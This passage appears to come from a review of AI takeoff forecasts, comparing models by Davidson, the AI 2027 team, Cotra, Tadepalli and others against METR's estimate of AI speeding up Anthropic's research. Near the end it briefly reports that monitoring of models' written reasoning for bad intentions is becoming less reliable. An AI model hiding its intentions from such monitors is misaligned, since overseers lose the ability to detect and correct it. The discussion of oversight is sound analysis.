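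By that standard, Anthropic may now be close. If its pace has doubled and would have been 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help, as METR tentatively estimates, AI accounts for about 40% of the current pace. The comparison is crude because people still choose the research directions.

The guide also doubts Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet or running on much more hardware, because developers would probably have used up those easy gains on the way to human level. Language models were indeed trained on much of the internet long before they could do research. This removes one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump at human level, but it doesn't affect the feedback from AI research.

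### Davidson's compute-centric models

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy replaced Bostrom's judgements with quantities that researchers could at least try to measure. It estimated a median of about three years between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Its most important inputs were the training compute needed for full automation, about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and the ratio between that and the compute needed for 20% automation, about 10,000 to one. Other inputs described how spending would grow and how chips and algorithms would improve as AI took over more of the research.

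The size of the gap largely determines how long the takeoff lasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years, or less once AI research accelerates progress. With a gap of only 100-fold, the takeoff would last less than two years. The forecast ends at full automation, so a ceiling well beyond that point has little effect on it.

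The threshold of 10^36 operations now looks high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Even if algorithms had become six times as efficient every year since 2020, 10^26 operations would equal about 5 × 10^30 in the report's units. That is about a twentieth of what the report assumes is needed to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. A forecaster who thinks AI can already automate that many would have to lower the threshold and expect full automation sooner.

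Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts where that takeoff ends, with AI that can fully automate AI research, and keeps the stock of chips fixed. Its three main inputs are the initial speedup in software progress from the new AI (2 to 32 times), the returns to software research, λ/β (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), and how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits (10^6 to 10^16 times).

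Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. If a year of progress is a tenfold gain, three years' worth is a thousandfold gain, well below the lowest ceiling they considered. Ten years' worth is a gain of 10^10, which exceeds some of their ceilings. The assumed limit therefore affects the 20% estimate much more than the 60% estimate.

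The estimated range for the limit is highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much more efficiently software could learn than a brain does. The limit would be lower if Byrnes is wrong that a much better learning algorithm remains to be found.

### The AI 2027 team's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. The nearest milestone it forecasts is an automated coder, meaning an AI system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected.

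By August, the team had three ways of forecasting the milestone: the length of coding tasks AI can do, AI companies' revenue, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred uplift. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

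```
5 × log2[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)]  ≈  21 months
```

which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.7 instead of 2 would add less than three months. Uncertainty about the rate of growth therefore matters more here than uncertainty about how much AI helps today.

The team members' overall forecasts remained far apart. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070. The team also changed the model so that better software has to go through a training run before it produces a better AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

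The November version focuses on the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They extrapolate from this and other evidence in several ways.

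| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

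Most of these methods draw on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the forecasters on the team now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts by the end of that year. Both milestones are close to the best human performance, so a ceiling hardly affects these dates unless it is also close to that level.

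The February date is the hardest to trust. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the few runs that match the new figure makes sense if the model was right and its inputs were slightly off, but if the model itself is wrong, those runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which few of the fast runs did, the forecast became slower.

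The difference between a takeoff in early 2027 and one in late 2028 may lie within METR's margin of error. If METR's lowest plausible figure for Anthropic's overall pace is right, the part due to AI would still be only about 1.2. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd also put the speed-up at about 1.2, and reported that takeoff was about two years away from that point in the default AI Futures model (Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

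The forecast is also sensitive to how quickly AI's judgement improves on work that is hard to score. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant with two kinds of research judgement. The first is skill at finding small experiments whose results carry over to large models. The second is skill at telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value. If both improve by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. Slowing the second to half a standard deviation delays that arrival to February 2029.

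A team could test the first kind of judgement within weeks by running the large experiment. Testing the second may require releasing a product and waiting to see whether customers find it useful. The lower rate is a guess, but there is good reason to expect a lower one, because self-improvement loops have repeatedly worked best where a computer can check the answer.

### If the acceleration compounds

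In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra starts from the estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and thinks it reasonable to expect this speed-up to keep growing as AI improves.

How much happens in the year depends on how quickly the acceleration compounds. Suppose progress begins at twice the old pace.

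| Future pace | Old-pace years of progress in the next year |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2.9 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 4.3 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 10.8 |

METR's evidence is mainly about the starting pace, and one doubling of that pace isn't enough to predict when the next will come. The table also leaves out how much progress superintelligence requires. If it requires three years of progress at the old pace, doubling the pace every year is almost fast enough to reach it within a year. If it requires ten, the pace has to double about every three months to reach it in that time.

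Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it depends on the tenfold estimate, which is itself uncertain. But Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it might meet the threshold very soon.

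In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a less dramatic conclusion from the same report. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. METR's findings strongly support the first claim, but their support for the second depends on three links in the feedback loop.

- **From more capable AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
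- **From more labour to more research.** Progress doubled without a severe shortage of compute for experiments. This rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but the shortage could still appear later.
- **From more research to more capable AI.** Some recent gains came because progress had become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so this link may be slightly stronger too.

Davidson therefore regards an explosion as more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

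Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused in the first place. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

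```
labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45
```

Making progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the usual labour if compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if the company also increases compute for experiments 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself caused less than half of the acceleration.

If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's estimate of labour and the 1.7-fold speed-up are both too high. The gain would also be harder to repeat, because the company would have to keep buying or reallocating chips to match its AI workers. But Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw at least some of the internal figures.

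### What AI developers expect

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) strongly expects that AI could keep advancing at its recent pace until it is improving itself, though he connects progress closely to compute. He bases this expectation on internal results, which outsiders cannot examine. Over the next few years, he expects AI systems to make gains at least as large as recent ones and to drive more of their own development.

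Pachocki gives no date for superintelligence and no estimate of a ceiling. He regards most new algorithms as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and writes that significant algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute. That favours a takeoff in which software and hardware improve together over one in which software races ahead on a fixed stock of chips. Pachocki also observes that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, much as in ronbodkin's slower forecast.

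The essay adds a source of delay that most forecasts exclude. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more, and thinks no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown, so Pachocki could agree with their model and still expect later dates.

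Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as AI more capable than large organisations of people, a higher standard than outperforming individual experts. They describe four routes to it: scaling up existing methods, discovering a new approach, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive improvement. Developers could follow several at once, so a failure of self-improvement would not by itself rule out superintelligence.

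They accept that self-improvement could produce faster-than-exponential growth, but regard it as a strong assumption that such growth would be sustained. In finite systems, obstacles usually slow such growth long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. These obstacles could slow or halt AI progress, and nobody knows at what level they would take effect.

Current trends could continue to the end of the decade, which would increase effective compute about a thousandfold. But Genewein and colleagues think current methods could equally reach their natural limits by then. They also point out that if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, thousandfold growth brings only three more steps. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also rises a thousandfold. Forecasting takeoff from effective compute therefore requires a further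 assumption about how ability grows with compute.

### Slower forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity and computers did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even when AI methods improve quickly, people take much longer to build useful products from them, and organisations take even longer to change how they work. A hospital, for instance, has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its procedures.

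This argument is mostly about speed, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that on some important tasks AI can't get far beyond human performance. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Success at the hardest proofs in mathematics is poor evidence against this view, because a proof doesn't depend on chance events or on other people's choices.

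According to *a distillation of ajeya cotra and arvind narayanan*, Cotra has since asked Narayanan about a future in which AI companies rapidly gave their own systems authority over a wide range of work, such as leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. The records Anthropic and OpenAI have published don't show AI systems with that kind of authority, since they mostly cover coding and well-defined research tasks under human direction.

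Cotra worries that such a test could warn us too late. A company might use its AI mainly for AI and chip research, and put off building a good personal assistant because that would be much easier after an intelligence explosion. The wider economy would then look normal until shortly before the largest changes.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring it by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields. Takeoff would be slow if each calendar year then brought two years of progress at the old pace, and fast if it brought a hundred. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect human-level systems soon but a slow takeoff in this sense.

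Other sceptics think AI may automate AI research and then struggle elsewhere. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms every expert as one more milestone in AI research. Many people who forecast longer timelines think this step depends on something else, such as collecting data in medicine, law or manufacturing. METR studied only AI research, so its report has little bearing on this step. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but does not claim to have settled it.

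The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. That will make experiments far easier, but in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert doubts that it will make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, good research ideas will become the scarce resource once the engineering is easy.

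Even some of the slower forecasts would have seemed fast a few years ago. Ege Erdil, who led the study of research returns in software such as Stockfish, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

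In November, several people moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Christiano, who proposed the output-based definition of a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are only now accepting evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and worries that some are overreacting.

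### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI forecasting had too few resolved predictions to show which forecasters and methods to trust. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

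| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

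The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

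The errors ran in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would suggest.

Todd's scores are a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown that rest only on past caution, but they are much weaker evidence about the ceiling. In the four cases at the start of this section, capability doubles within 1.6 years even when the ceiling is only four times the starting level. Someone who expected that doubling to take three years would be badly wrong about the pace, but improvement would still level off soon afterward.

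AI has solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried them had failed to solve, so its ceiling in mathematics is above the level people had reached. These results don't show how much further AI can go in mathematics, or that its ceiling is also above the human level in running a company or choosing a research programme.

Todd blames some of his errors on misreading percentages. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. This rule fails near the top of the scale, because a score of 94% cannot double no matter how much the models can still improve.
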